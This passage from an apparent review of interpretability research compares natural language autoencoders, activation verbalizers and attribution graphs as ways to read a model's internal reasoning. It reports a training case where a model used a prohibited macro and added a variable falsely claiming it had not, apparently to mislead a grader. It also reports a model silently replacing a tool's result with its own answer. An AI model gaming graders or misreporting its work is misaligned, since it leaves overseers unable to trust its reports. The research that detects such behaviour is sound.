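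Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the share of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, but it seems to rise on smaller open models. Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three such models and had a language model check each claim against the text up to that point. The share of unsupported claims rose as reconstruction improved, ending between 78% and 84%. Zhang and Turner trained an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and found that 21% of its claims were plausible after the warm start but only 7.6% after reinforcement learning. Some of these figures may look worse than they are, since a correct guess about the next words can count as unsupported. But the same judge scored every stage, so this doesn't easily explain the rise.

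The explanations also became more informative during the same training. Lek and colleagues asked a judge questions such as who lent a book to whom. They gave it either the right explanation or one for a very similar text with a different answer. After the warm start, the right explanation made the correct answer roughly two to three times as probable as the wrong explanation did. A few hundred updates later, the ratio was between about three and eleven. More training can therefore give an auditor both more useful information and more false statements.

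Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust a claim more if it appears in the explanations of several tokens. They tested this rule by running the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counting how often each claim about the final token also appeared in the explanations of the earlier ones. Repeated claims were more likely to be true.

The rule may not extend to layers, because the translators for different layers may make the same errors. Each starts as a copy of the same model and learns from the same kind of descriptions. A calculation with partly made-up numbers shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose a detail appears at one layer and, like the average detail, has a 24% chance of being true. Suppose also that explanations at other layers repeat true details three times as often as false ones. If the layers' errors are independent, finding the detail at two more layers multiplies the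 odds by nine and raises the probability to about 74%, but if the layers share all their errors, the probability stays at 24%.

The test on tokens gives some reason for optimism, because repetition was informative even though a single NLA wrote all ten explanations. But those explanations described different activations, and activations at neighbouring layers of one position may vary less, since each layer only adds to what is already there. Nobody appears to have measured this, but a simple experiment could use texts with known contents to compare claims that repeat across layers with claims that repeat when V describes one layer several times. If both kinds are true equally often, the extra layers add no evidence.

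Even if repetition across layers turns out to be informative, using it to choose what goes in a chain favours the wrong content. The topic of a text persists through many layers, while an intermediate result such as 21 may be prominent at only a few. A reader who discards everything that appears only once will therefore lose intermediate results and be left with the topic.

Training can also penalise false claims directly. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* added 50 rounds of training in which a language model rewarded V for true claims about the text and penalised false ones. This made the checkable claims substantially more accurate, but when the judge was used from the start of training, V's texts became vague and full of hedges. Even the 50 added rounds made V worse at detecting concepts that the experimenters had injected into the model. A plausible reason is that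 an injected concept isn't in the text, so a judge that compares V's claims with the text may mark a correct observation about the activation as false. The judge could also penalise correct claims about intermediate steps that the model never writes down.

### Identifying a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld object, as mentioned earlier, that a text can identify an activation without correctly describing what it does. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

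1. R's score depends only on how close the rebuilt activation is to the original.
2. To bring R close, a text only has to pick out the right activation.
3. A text can pick out an activation and be wrong about what that activation does in the model.
4. Therefore, a good score is not evidence that the text is right about what the activation does.

Their example is an explanation with two claims, that apologetic words such as "sorry" activate the state and that the model has decided to soften bad news. The apologetic words identify the state, so R may need only the first claim to rebuild the activation. If so, R would do just as well if the second claim were deleted or replaced with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class.

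The training objective makes the first premise true by definition. The best evidence for the second comes from an experiment in which Zhang and Turner had Claude write false descriptions for the warm start. After reinforcement learning, this NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for an NLA with a normal warm start, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Almost all of Claude's false descriptions still quoted the last word of the text correctly, and this may have been enough for the NLA to reach that FVE. An NLA that learned only from the final paragraph of each normal description, which covers the end of the text, reached 0.67.

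An earlier translator with a very similar design shows the same thing on a smaller scale. Its second model rebuilt activations from descriptions, and in 95.7% of cases the rebuilt activation was closer to the correct original than to any other in a set of 1,000. But for a text about Alice giving apples to Bob, the description was about Sarah giving away marbles.

The third premise is harder to test, because we rarely know whether a claim about what an activation does is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from V's texts and found that R's error grew most when the deleted claim was true, less when it was false but related to the text, and least when it was unrelated. The gap between true and false claims seems to favour reconstruction. According to Šekrst and Geld, however, we should expect this order if R's error depends on how close a text is to the right region of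 activation space and true claims are merely the closest on average. All the deleted claims were about the input text, so the experiment didn't test any claim about the model's processing. Even for claims about the text, the trends were too noisy to check individual claims.

The argument may understate how much R can detect. If an activation contains a direction for "soften the bad news", a text that mentions softening should help R more than a text about social class. The score would then provide some evidence for the clause, because the purpose is part of what the activation contains. But every link in a chain is a claim about how higher layers use the activation, and the score can't provide evidence about that. R has only the layers up to the one that V describes, so nothing in its training depends on what higher layers do with the activation.

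Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't rely on the reconstruction score alone, so the case studies described earlier are a fair test of whether V's descriptions are accurate. V's account of the rigged calculator was a claim about the model's processing, and an attribution graph independently supported it. The explanations of language switching led the researchers to a fault in the training data. Editing explanations also changed the model's behaviour, although Šekrst and Geld point out that the confirmation came from these steering experiments, not the reconstruction score.

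These successes are case studies, not a random sample, so they show that V's accounts of processing can be right but not how often they are. The researchers also found that V's texts agreed strongly with the features that another tool detects in the same activations. But V's claims were often more specific than those features, so the agreement doesn't confirm the extra detail.

The evidence is weakest for claims about motives. In a training transcript from Claude Mythos Preview, the model used a macro although the instructions prohibited it, then added a variable indicating that it had not. V's texts described the variable as a way to mislead a grader. That is a claim about purpose, and V could have written the same thing if the state represented only the contradiction between the variable and the code. Šekrst and Geld note that researchers can check explanations of ordinary behaviour by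 other means, but often lack such checks for hidden goals and deception, which are the main reason to want the tool.

They propose three conditions for using explanations as evidence. Researchers should test a sample of the claims about what activations do by intervening on the model, list all such claims separately from those that only identify an activation, and report V's error rate on checkable claims as a minimum for its error rate on the rest. In a chain, "spider" at layer 30 would go in one list and "the model uses this to look up the number of legs" in the other, marked as a hypothesis until someone tests it.

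### When the translator knows the answer itself

A translator that is a language model can also add knowledge of its own. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested whether we can learn anything about a model from translators that we couldn't learn from its input. They used two methods that predate NLAs, Patchscopes and a translator trained on Pan and colleagues' questions, to answer factual questions, such as which currency a country uses, from activations. As a baseline, they gave the same language model the input text and the question, without activations.

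On Llama-3.1-8B, the trained translator and the baseline each answered 64% of the questions correctly, while Patchscopes answered 38%. On a second model, the baseline beat both the translator and Patchscopes. In another test, a model was trained to reconstruct the input text from the activations, and the questions were answered from that reconstruction. The resulting scores were close to the trained translator's on most tasks. A good score on such questions is therefore no evidence that a translator describes anything beyond the input.

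For a stricter test, the researchers trained the target model on invented people, so that it knew facts the translator did not. When people's names fitted their attributes, such as a name typical of the person's country, the trained translator identified the country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, accuracy fell to 3%, and the translator's answers matched the original, stereotypical pairings better than what the target model had learned. With made-up names and attributes, both methods scored zero on all six questions.

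Li and colleagues then trained the translator, instead of the target, on the made-up facts. A faithful translator should have found nothing, but this one gave the "correct" answer for 12% to 45% of people, depending on the question. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so some of these matches were probably luck.

Newer translators do better but still have this problem. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles recovered some facts about invented people, as described earlier. Other researchers then tested these oracles on Qwen3-32B while keeping the visible words constant. They collected 54 short phrases that the model wrote both when a maths problem was complete and when it lacked necessary information. The oracle had to determine from the activations whether anything was missing, and it gave the same answer in both situations for 53 of the 54 phrases. On topics that Qwen3 censors, an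 oracle sometimes revealed more when it received no activation. However, the same group also found that an oracle detected weak steering towards talking like a pirate before the text showed any sign of it.

In the NLA audit of the model that exploited errors in reward models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started V from a copy of that altered model, so V's own weights contained knowledge of the fictional research paper behind the behaviour. V could have named the paper because the activation cued knowledge already in its weights. This hardly matters for an audit, where the auditor wants to find the cause by any route, but it matters a great deal for a chain, which is supposed to show when and at which layer the knowledge became active. NLAs at later layers did not mention reward models, which suggests that V did depend on the activation to some extent.

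*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* provides stronger evidence from secret-word models. Three versions of one model, each with a different secret word, received the same input text, but V produced a different answer for each. V can't have got these answers from the text or from its own knowledge, so it must have used the activation. This doesn't show that V uses the activation for every claim it makes.

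Translators also leave out things that the activation contains. On problems such as "4 * 7 =", the translator with the marbles never gave a correct two-digit answer, but a simple linear classifier on the same activations identified the first digit every time. A chain can thus miss a step that the model took and include one that only the translator took. If V itself infers "spider" from traces of "spins webs", the chain will show "spider" at the first layer where those traces are readable. The chain will also tend to resemble a competent person's reasoning, which makes readers believe it.

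### A warm start that invites a story

Claude wrote the warm-start descriptions under instructions to focus on what a language model must be "thinking about" where the text ends. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this prompt is deliberately leading, in order to prepare V for its task, and that it introduces unknown biases. To limit these biases, they used mostly ordinary documents instead of conversations, since ordinary documents have no assistant whose motives Claude could speculate about.

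The instructions also suggest mentioning features such as the momentum of a story or argument, or a causal premise whose consequence "must now follow". A translator that learns this style will often end its texts by pointing to what comes next. When someone arranges such texts by layer, each one seems to lead to the next, whether or not the model's layers are connected in that way.

Zhang and Turner tested how much of the initial style survives reinforcement learning. In one version of the warm start, every description ended with the sentence that Carthage must be destroyed. Reinforcement learning removed this sentence from all of V's texts in fewer than 100 rounds. In another version, Claude wrote the descriptions so that they expressed a love of Carthage throughout, for instance by comparing the momentum of a list to Carthage's trading networks. After 100 rounds, 9% of the texts still mentioned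 Carthage, and after 200 rounds, 0.6% did.

This is reassuring about biases that are the same for every activation, because they take up space without helping R. But the false descriptions in their other experiment mostly survived, and those varied with the text, so R could learn to use them. A habit of attributing plans and expectations to the model would also vary with the text, so it is more like the false descriptions than like Carthage. One could test for this habit by training two NLAs for the same layer, one with a warm start that never mentions thoughts, plans or expectations. If only the other NLA describes a plan, the plan may come from its warm start.

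### Gaps that a reader fills

A reader has to choose which parts of the explanations to combine into an account. Each of V's texts contains four or five short passages, so picking one passage from each of six layers allows up to 5⁶ = 15,625 sequences. A few of these are likely to form a good story by chance.

Summarising with a language model doesn't remove this freedom, and it may hide signs of trouble. In the tests for a hidden code, removing contradictions from V's texts made R's reconstructions much worse. The contradictory claims therefore contained information about the activation, perhaps because V was uncertain or the activation was a mixture. A fluent summary leaves out such claims, so the reader doesn't know about them.

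Leaving out token positions can change what the texts appear to show. In the rigged calculator case, V's texts mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model was registering the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone. A summary that combined the texts without their positions could easily have described a deliberate lie.

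Šekrst and Geld compare V's explanations with research on people's accounts of themselves. In a study of a patient whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated, the speaking hemisphere saw a chicken claw and the other saw a snow scene. The patient's left hand pointed to a shovel. Asked why, he said the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed. The speaking hemisphere had observed the claw and the shovel correctly but supplied a false link between them. A reader who sees "spider" at one layer and "8" at another could make a similar mistake. This is only an analogy, and nobody seems to have measured how often readers of chains invent links.

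Some precautions take little effort. Researchers can decide which positions, layers and kinds of claim to follow before they read any explanations. They can also require a summarising model to quote the passage behind each step, keep contradictions, and write "no link found" where the explanations contain no explicit link.

### Rewarding more than the average

One way to reduce confabulation is to change what R has to do. In Flow-NLA, the method by Lek and colleagues that models all the activations compatible with a text, R no longer has to produce the activation from the text alone. It also receives a noisy copy,

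x = ah + bε, with a² + b² = 1,

where h is the activation (after some rescaling), ε is random noise, and a and b set the mixture. R uses the text to work out which part of x is noise. V's reward is

−½ ∫ E‖ε − ε̂‖² dλ,

where ε̂ is R's estimate of the noise and λ = log(a²/b²) runs from −8, which is almost pure noise, to 8, which is almost pure activation. A text thus earns a reward if it helps R at any level of noise.

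In the earlier example with four possible directions, V gained nothing from writing "horizontal" because left and right average to zero. Now suppose the activation points right and the noise has moved it halfway towards up. Without the text, R has to predict something between up and right. With the text, R can rule out up, so V gains from writing something true but incomplete. This may weaken the incentive for V to invent a specific detail, though Lek and colleagues haven't shown that this is why the method works.

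They compared the two methods on three models:

| Model | Claims without support: standard NLA | Claims without support: Flow-NLA | Classification accuracy: standard NLA | Classification accuracy: Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

The classification column shows how well a judge could answer questions about the source text from the explanations. Those scores barely fell when unsupported claims were reduced. For two of the three models, Flow-NLA was slightly worse at predicting whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification. Most of Flow-NLA's claims still lack support, and Lek and colleagues note that the new reward doesn't guarantee that a text is faithful to the model's mechanism.

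### Example texts that anyone can check

De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, avoid descriptions altogether. Their translator, called a MAEM, receives a direction v and writes a piece of ordinary text that should produce a similar activation. To check the text x, one runs it through the model under study and computes

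s(v, x) = maxₜ cos(v, hₜ(x)),

the highest cosine between v and the activation at any position t of the text. This score is also the reward in training. It comes from the unchanged model, so there is no R that could develop a private code with the translator.

On layer 42 of Qwen3.6-27B, single MAEM texts reached an average cosine of 0.80 with the original activations after subtracting the mean activation, compared with 0.60 for the best match in ten million tokens of existing text. In one example, the prompt is a question about the state flag that shows a large mammal whose name rhymes with "chair". The MAEM text described a brown bear on a state flag, although the prompt never mentions a bear. On 92 such prompts with an unstated intermediate step, at least one of eight MAEM texts named the step in 50.0% of cases. The rate was 20.7% for the J-lens at the same layer and 81.5% for an NLA,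 whose texts were about four times as long.

A high score shows that the example produces a similar activation, but not which part is responsible. The text about the bear also ends with almost the same words as the prompt, and these may account for much of the similarity. An example, unlike a description, can be tested directly by changing "bear" to "wolf" and running the text again. If the cosine similarity hardly falls, the mention of a bear contributed little to it.

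The method also fails on some features. For 6.5% of the features that De Schamphelaere and colleagues tried, none of 64 texts activated the feature, and features related to lists and tables failed far more often than those for topics. The examples are also less varied than real text, so they can make a feature seem narrower than it is. When the researchers told the model to write a neutral sentence and either focus on a topic or merely mention it, the MAEM named the topic more often after the mention (57.1% against 23.8%). It may therefore pick up what the prompt makes prominent more than what the model is focusing on.

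Example texts are useful for chains because they are real inputs, so the model's own layers can process them further. Nobody seems to have used this advantage yet. Researchers could find an example whose activation at layer 30 matches the original, run the model on to layer 50, and compare the two activations there. If examples with a spider match at both layers and examples with an ant match at neither, the animal matters at both. The rest of each example would have to stay the same, because attention also brings in information from the other words.

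### Controls for a chain

A chain can look right for reasons unrelated to the computation, so researchers need to compare it with chains that lack the relevant information. Readability is useless as a score, because the false chains may be just as readable. A better score is how well a judge who sees only the chain can predict something about the model, such as a mistake it makes or the result of an intervention. If y is what actually happened, the chain's advantage over a control is

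log p(y | chain) − log p(y | control chain),

where p is the probability the judge gives to y. Lek and colleagues use this measure for single explanations.

The shuffled-layers control contains the same texts in a random order, without layer numbers. If the judge predicts as well from it as from the original chain, the chain may contain useful facts, but their order adds nothing. The last few layers should stay in place, because explanations there often mention the next word, and a judge could recognise the correct order from that alone.

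To test whether a judge uses the whole chain, the researchers replace one or more texts with those from a closely related prompt. For the spider prompt, the texts for the middle layers could come from the prompt about the animal that makes honey. A judge who still predicts "8" with the same confidence isn't using the middle of the chain. The replacement has to be similar, since a text about an unrelated topic would be too easy to spot. De Schamphelaere and colleagues also correct for judges who agree too readily. They ask whether a text names the right concept, ask again with a concept from a different item, and subtract the second rate of agreement from the first.

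In one control, a language model guesses the chain from the prompt and some sample explanations, without access to any activations. This extends the baseline that Li and colleagues used for single answers, and it is probably the hardest control to beat. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* cites Karvonen and colleagues, who found that several methods that read activations, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

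The guessers, which see only the prompt, should include a copy of the model under study, which makes the same mistakes, and a stronger model, which may infer more from the prompt. The fairest test uses cases where the prompt can't reveal the answer, such as versions of one model with different secret knowledge. A guesser would have to write the same chain for every version, while a translator that reads the activations should produce a different chain for each.

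## How circuit analysis connects the steps

A translator turns one activation at a time into text, so readers have to infer how the texts connect. Circuit analysis tries to measure these connections by breaking a model's computation into small parts and estimating how much each part contributes to the next. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the version that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later used to check their explanations. This version produces an attribution graph, which maps how a model reached one output on one prompt.

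### A stand-in for the MLP blocks

Ameisen and colleagues thought that the model's own neurons mix too many unrelated concepts to serve as the parts. They therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLP blocks with features that are easier to interpret. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer. If xₗ is the residual stream at layer l, the activities of that layer's features are

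aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗxₗ),

where training sets the matrix Eₗ, and JumpReLU keeps every number above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. A feature can add to the output of the MLP block at its own layer and at every later one. The transcoder's estimate of the MLP output at layer l is therefore

ŷₗ = D(1→l)a₁ + D(2→l)a₂ + … + D(l→l)aₗ,

where each D is another learned matrix. Training minimises the squared distance between this estimate and the real output, summed over all layers, plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive on any one token.

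Letting features write to several layers makes the graphs shorter, because models often strengthen the same concept over many layers in a row. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders that each covered one layer produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features at layer 1. Someone who reads "Copenhagen" in seven successive translations could likewise mistake one step for seven. But the repetition may matter, because in the layer-by-layer graph, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two then reinforced each other. The cross-layer graph can't show this, so if the original model works that way, the graph misrepresents the mechanism.

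The largest transcoder for Claude Haiku 3.5 has 30 million features, about 235 of them active on an average token, and its estimates of the MLP outputs have a normalised error of about 22%. Putting a transcoder in place of the MLP blocks gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement agreed with the original about the most likely next token on half of the prompts. (These were prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so the easiest ones were excluded.)

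That isn't good enough to explain a particular output, so Ameisen and colleagues adjust the replacement for each prompt. They fix the attention patterns (how much each head draws on each position) and the numbers that normalise the activations at their values from the original run. They then add an error term at each layer and position, equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's estimate. This "local replacement model" gives exactly the original's output on that prompt. The adjustments guarantee the match, so it isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to an approximation of a curve around one point, which matches the curve there but diverges from it further away.

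### Edges and influence in a small example

With the attention patterns and normalisation fixed, everything between one feature and the next is linear. The direct effect of feature s on feature t, which is the edge between them, is then

aₛ × w(s→t),

where aₛ is the activity of s, and w(s→t) is how strongly the input of t responds to s by all routes that pass through no other feature. Some of these routes stay at one position, and others run through attention heads to later positions. Besides features, the graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the likely outputs. Error nodes have no incoming edges, because nobody knows what produced them.

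A small example with made-up numbers has three nodes: a "Dallas" feature, a "Texas" feature and the score of the output "Austin". Dallas has an activity of 2 and a weight of 1.5 to Texas, so the edge between them is 2 × 1.5 = 3. If Texas has a threshold of 1, this input exceeds it and Texas has an activity of 3. Texas has a weight of 2 to Austin, so that edge is 3 × 2 = 6. Dallas also has a direct edge of 2 to Austin, so Austin's score is 6 + 2 = 8.

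To rank nodes by their total influence, including indirect effects, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale each node's incoming edges to add up to one. If the matrix A holds the results, A² holds the strengths of all two-step paths, A³ those of all three-step paths, and so on. The total is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix. In the example, Texas gets all its input from Dallas, so that entry is 1. Austin gets 6/8 = 0.75 of its input from Texas and 0.25 from Dallas. The influence of Dallas on Austin is 0.25 directly plus 1 × 0.75 through Texas. The two-step route therefore carries three times as much as the shortcut.

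Now suppose that a fifth of Texas's input comes from an error node. Then 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 of the influence on Austin starts at that error, and 0.85 starts at Dallas. Ameisen and colleagues define the replacement score as the share of influence that traces back to the prompt's tokens. The score was 0.61 in one example graph, made with their largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, so almost 40% of the influence began at errors. A more lenient score, which gives partial credit for nodes with mostly explained inputs, was 0.80 for the same graph.

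The graph also predicts the effects of interventions. Removing Texas should lower Austin's score from 8 to 2. Halving Dallas should halve every downstream value, because Texas's input of 1.5 is still above the threshold. But if Dallas falls to 0.6, Texas's input falls to 0.9, which is below the threshold, so Texas switches off. Austin's score is then 0.6, not the 2.4 that simple scaling would give. The edges are accurate only for changes that leave the same features active.

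### From Dallas to Austin, and on to Sacramento

In Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the same method is applied to Claude Haiku 3.5.

 

The researchers gave the model the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". They grouped features with similar meanings by hand and traced the edges between the groups. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate features for saying a capital. Both of these activated groups lead to features for saying "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut that bypasses Texas, so the model reaches "Austin" both with and without the Texas step. A chain of translations can't distinguish these two routes.

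Lindsey and colleagues then tested the graph on the real model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the features for saying a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the features for saying a capital and left the Texas features largely intact. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from the same prompt written about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

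Like the J-lens swaps on two-hop questions, this supports the causal claim for this prompt. It doesn't rule out the shortcut, since a strong enough swap can override a second route that is still working. The graph shows that second route. Lindsey and colleagues also needed stronger injections for some replacements that weren't US states, perhaps because those features fit less naturally into this circuit.

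Graphs can also show how a fact moves from one position to another. The R-lens gives "basketball" at the name "Michael Jordan", before the prompt asks about a sport. In the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues traced such basketball features to the output, where they raise the score of "basketball" and lower that of "football". A second route, from the words "plays" and "sport", raises the scores of sports in general. Suppressing either route had a large effect on the answer but a smaller effect on the other route, so the two routes run in parallel.

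Some computations don't follow the sequence of steps a person would use. To add 36 and 59, Haiku 3.5 uses one set of features to work out that the last digit is 5 and others to estimate the size of the sum, then combines them into 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a first number ending in 6, the model kept its estimate of the size but changed the last digit, confidently answering 98. A reader who expected the model to add 6 and 9 and carry the one, as a person would, could easily find words for that procedure in a chain of translations.

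### Candidates that appear and candidates that don't

The couplet about the carrot shows how a graph can represent alternatives. Lindsey and colleagues found that, at the line break, features for the rhyme activated features for both "rabbit" and "habit". The rabbit features had positive edges to the output "rabbit" at the end of the next line. When the researchers suppressed both words and injected "green" at different tokens, the final word changed only if they intervened at the line break.

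These are two candidates for the same slot, with measured activities and effects. That makes them closer to a hypothesis space than a list of associated words would be, though the activities aren't probabilities. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or the transcoder lacks features for some of the words.

Alternatives the model has suppressed are harder to find, because a graph normally includes only active features. Haiku 3.5 has "can't answer" features that switch off when it recognises a name. To explain why it answers a question about Michael Jordan, researchers have to notice that these features are missing from the graph. They found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", for whom the features stay on. Because there are tens of millions of inactive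 features, researchers need a good guess about what to compare.

### Where the graphs fall short

The graph describes a local replacement model, which matches the original model less closely as effects pass through more layers. Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes to both models. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4, and the differences grew considerably over further layers. Long paths are therefore less trustworthy than single edges. Still, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model, so the graph is a useful guide to which interventions to try.

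Some of the experiments used to confirm the graph are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers usually hold a range of layers at chosen values during an intervention, so direct effects within that range automatically agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's final output as the most important evidence. Ameisen and colleagues also note that they typically change whole groups of features at once and choose the range of layers with the largest effect, so these experiments test the graph only coarsely.

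On unusual inputs, the errors can hide the steps that led to the output. When a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling and Haiku 3.5 refused, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace the refusal back to what the model had detected in the request.

The most serious gap in the links between positions is that the graph shows what an attention head moved but doesn't explain why the head attended to those positions. For the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", it shows that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not that this happened because the earlier "Sally" also followed "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph traces the answer "B" to the token after "(B)" but leaves out how the model identified 1945 as correct.

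*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) fills part of this gap by explaining attention patterns through interactions between features and adding the results to the graph. A head's attention depends on a match between two positions, so the explanation has to consider pairs of features, one from each position. With a hundred active features at each position, a single match involves 10,000 pairs.

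Reading a graph also takes a lot of work. Pruning removes about nine in ten nodes and loses a fifth of the explained behaviour, but the remaining graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made it easier to produce graphs for open models and explore them interactively on Neuronpedia, but someone still has to interpret them. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even they explain only a small part of the computation.

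Finally, the labels on the nodes are themselves translations. People or language models write them after looking at texts on which a feature is active, and they make mistakes, so our description of an edge can be false even when the edge is accurate. Ameisen and colleagues first mistook a feature that detects the addition of numbers ending in 6 and 9 for one that represents a sum ending in 5. They could correct the label because they were able to test the feature on every two-digit addition, but nobody can test a feature related to refusal on every relevant input. Labels can also be too broad. Of all the features that seemed to mean "say 'during'", none was active on all twelve prompts that Haiku 3.5 completes with that word.

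### From one prompt to a rule

A graph can support a causal claim about one prompt, but a claim about a general rule needs connections that hold across prompts. The transcoder's virtual weights are candidates for such connections because they are the same for every input. The virtual weight between two features measures how well what one feature writes to the residual stream matches what the other reads from it.

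Circuit analysis works well for addition. Ameisen and colleagues considered only features active on problems that add two numbers below 100, and most of the connections between these features made sense. For example, features for saying a number ending in 5 receive input from features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. These connections are close to a readable rule that covers all 10,000 problems.

The largest virtual weights often connect unrelated features that are never active together. These interference weights arise because millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions. Favoring pairs of features that are active together removes many of these weights, but it also hides cases where one feature keeps another inactive. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) study the problem in a one-layer transformer, scoring each weight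 by how much it affects the output and whether it helps or harms. If researchers still need a one-layer model to identify interference weights, they are a long way from a set of rules for how features interact in a model like Claude.

### One case with both methods

The rigged calculator is the clearest case in which researchers used both explanations and a graph to study the same output. Automated audits had found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored surprising tool results. In the transcript that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined, the system prompt said that tool outputs were hidden from the user for security reasons, but it also told the model to report results accurately. The model gave its own answer, 491, instead of the tool's 492, and didn't mention the conflict.

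According to the explanations, the model looked back at an answer it had already worked out, but the explanations alone couldn't establish this link between two positions. The attribution graph showed features for "ends in 91" on the tokens of the original question, before the tool call. At the final answer, these features contributed more than an "ends in 92" feature on the tool's output. This difference decides between the two answers, since they differ only in their last digit.

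The graph showed where the answer was stored and compared the influence of the two sources, while the explanations suggested that the model registered the discrepancy as it answered. Neither method explains why the model relied more on its own calculation than on the tool; a graph with fixed attention patterns can only measure that imbalance. A further test could suppress the "ends in 91" features on the question and check whether the answer changes to 492.

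Fraser-Taliente and colleagues propose this order of work in general, using NLAs to suggest hypotheses with little effort and more demanding methods to check them. One successful case doesn't show how often a graph would confirm an explanation. To measure that, researchers would need to choose the transcripts and write down what the explanations predict before computing any graph.

The table compares the methods on what a chain would need.

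| | NLA explanations | J-lens readouts | Attribution graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Free text, with many false details | Ranked single tokens | Features with labels written afterwards |
| Causal links | None without an intervention | None without an intervention | Estimated for each pair of active features |
| Inputs from other positions | Sometimes suggested, never measured | Not shown | Measured, but not why attention chose them |
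| Coverage | One layer per NLA, and 60% to 80% of the variance there | Upper two-thirds of the layers, and at most 10% of the variance | All layers, with gaps at error nodes; useful on about a quarter of prompts |
| Cost | Hundreds of processor-hours per layer for a 27-billion-parameter model, then about 500 tokens per activation | A few processor-hours, then almost nothing | A large transcoder to train, then expert labour for each prompt |
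| Checkability | Claims about the text are easy to check; others need editing experiments | Swaps along the same directions | Each edge predicts the result of an intervention |

### Paths that cancel

Because the influence score uses absolute values, it doesn't show when two routes cancel. If the direct edge from Dallas to Austin in the small example were −6 instead of 2, Austin's score would be 6 − 6 = 0, and removing Dallas would leave it at 0. Dallas would still have an influence of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The cancellation can still be found from the signed edges in the graph.

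Liu and colleagues keep the signs by assigning a contribution to every path from input to output. They start from a neutral baseline input and move gradually to the real one, with α going from 0 to 1. For a path that starts at input n₀ and runs through neurons n₁, n₂ and so on to the output nₗ, the contribution is

C = ∫₀¹ (∂nₗ/∂nₗ₋₁) … (∂n₂/∂n₁)(∂n₁/∂n₀)(∂n₀/∂α) dα.

Each factor is the effect of one step on the next. The contributions of all paths add up exactly to the difference between the real output and the baseline output, and the contributions of the paths through a neuron add up to that neuron's contribution. In the changed example, if we ignore the threshold, the path through Texas contributes +6 and the direct path contributes −6.

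A network with 784 inputs and twelve layers of 128 neurons has about 10²⁸ paths, too many to list. Liu and colleagues instead build paths step by step. For each partial path, they compute an upper limit on the strength of any path that completes it, and they always extend the partial path with the highest limit. When a finished path is stronger than every remaining limit, it must be the strongest one left. The running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of paths they requested, and a laptop could handle this network.

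In a smaller network that recognises handwritten digits, Liu and colleagues examined a neuron that was very active on images of a 3 but hardly affected the score for "3". Some of its 16,384 onward paths strongly raised the score and others strongly lowered it, so their effects cancelled out. A method that measured only the neuron's net effect would have suggested that later layers ignored it. The researchers tested their method on image classifiers and a model of the mouse retina. Language models would be harder, because attention adds routes between positions. If the method can handle them, it would help with a problem that affects every test by removal, which is that removing a step can change nothing even when the step matters.

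### Circuits made of neurons

Several groups now argue that circuit analysis doesn't need a transcoder. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as the features of sparse autoencoders, which split activations into a small number of active features. They trace circuits directly on the neurons, with no extra training. In a task that goes from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, they find small sets of neurons for the city-to-state step and can steer them to change the model's output.

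In their 2025 comparison, Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoder features beat neurons on every measure they used. But they selected neurons by activation strength, while Arora and colleagues select them by estimated effect on the output. A moderately active neuron can still have a large effect on the output, so the selection method may explain much of the difference.

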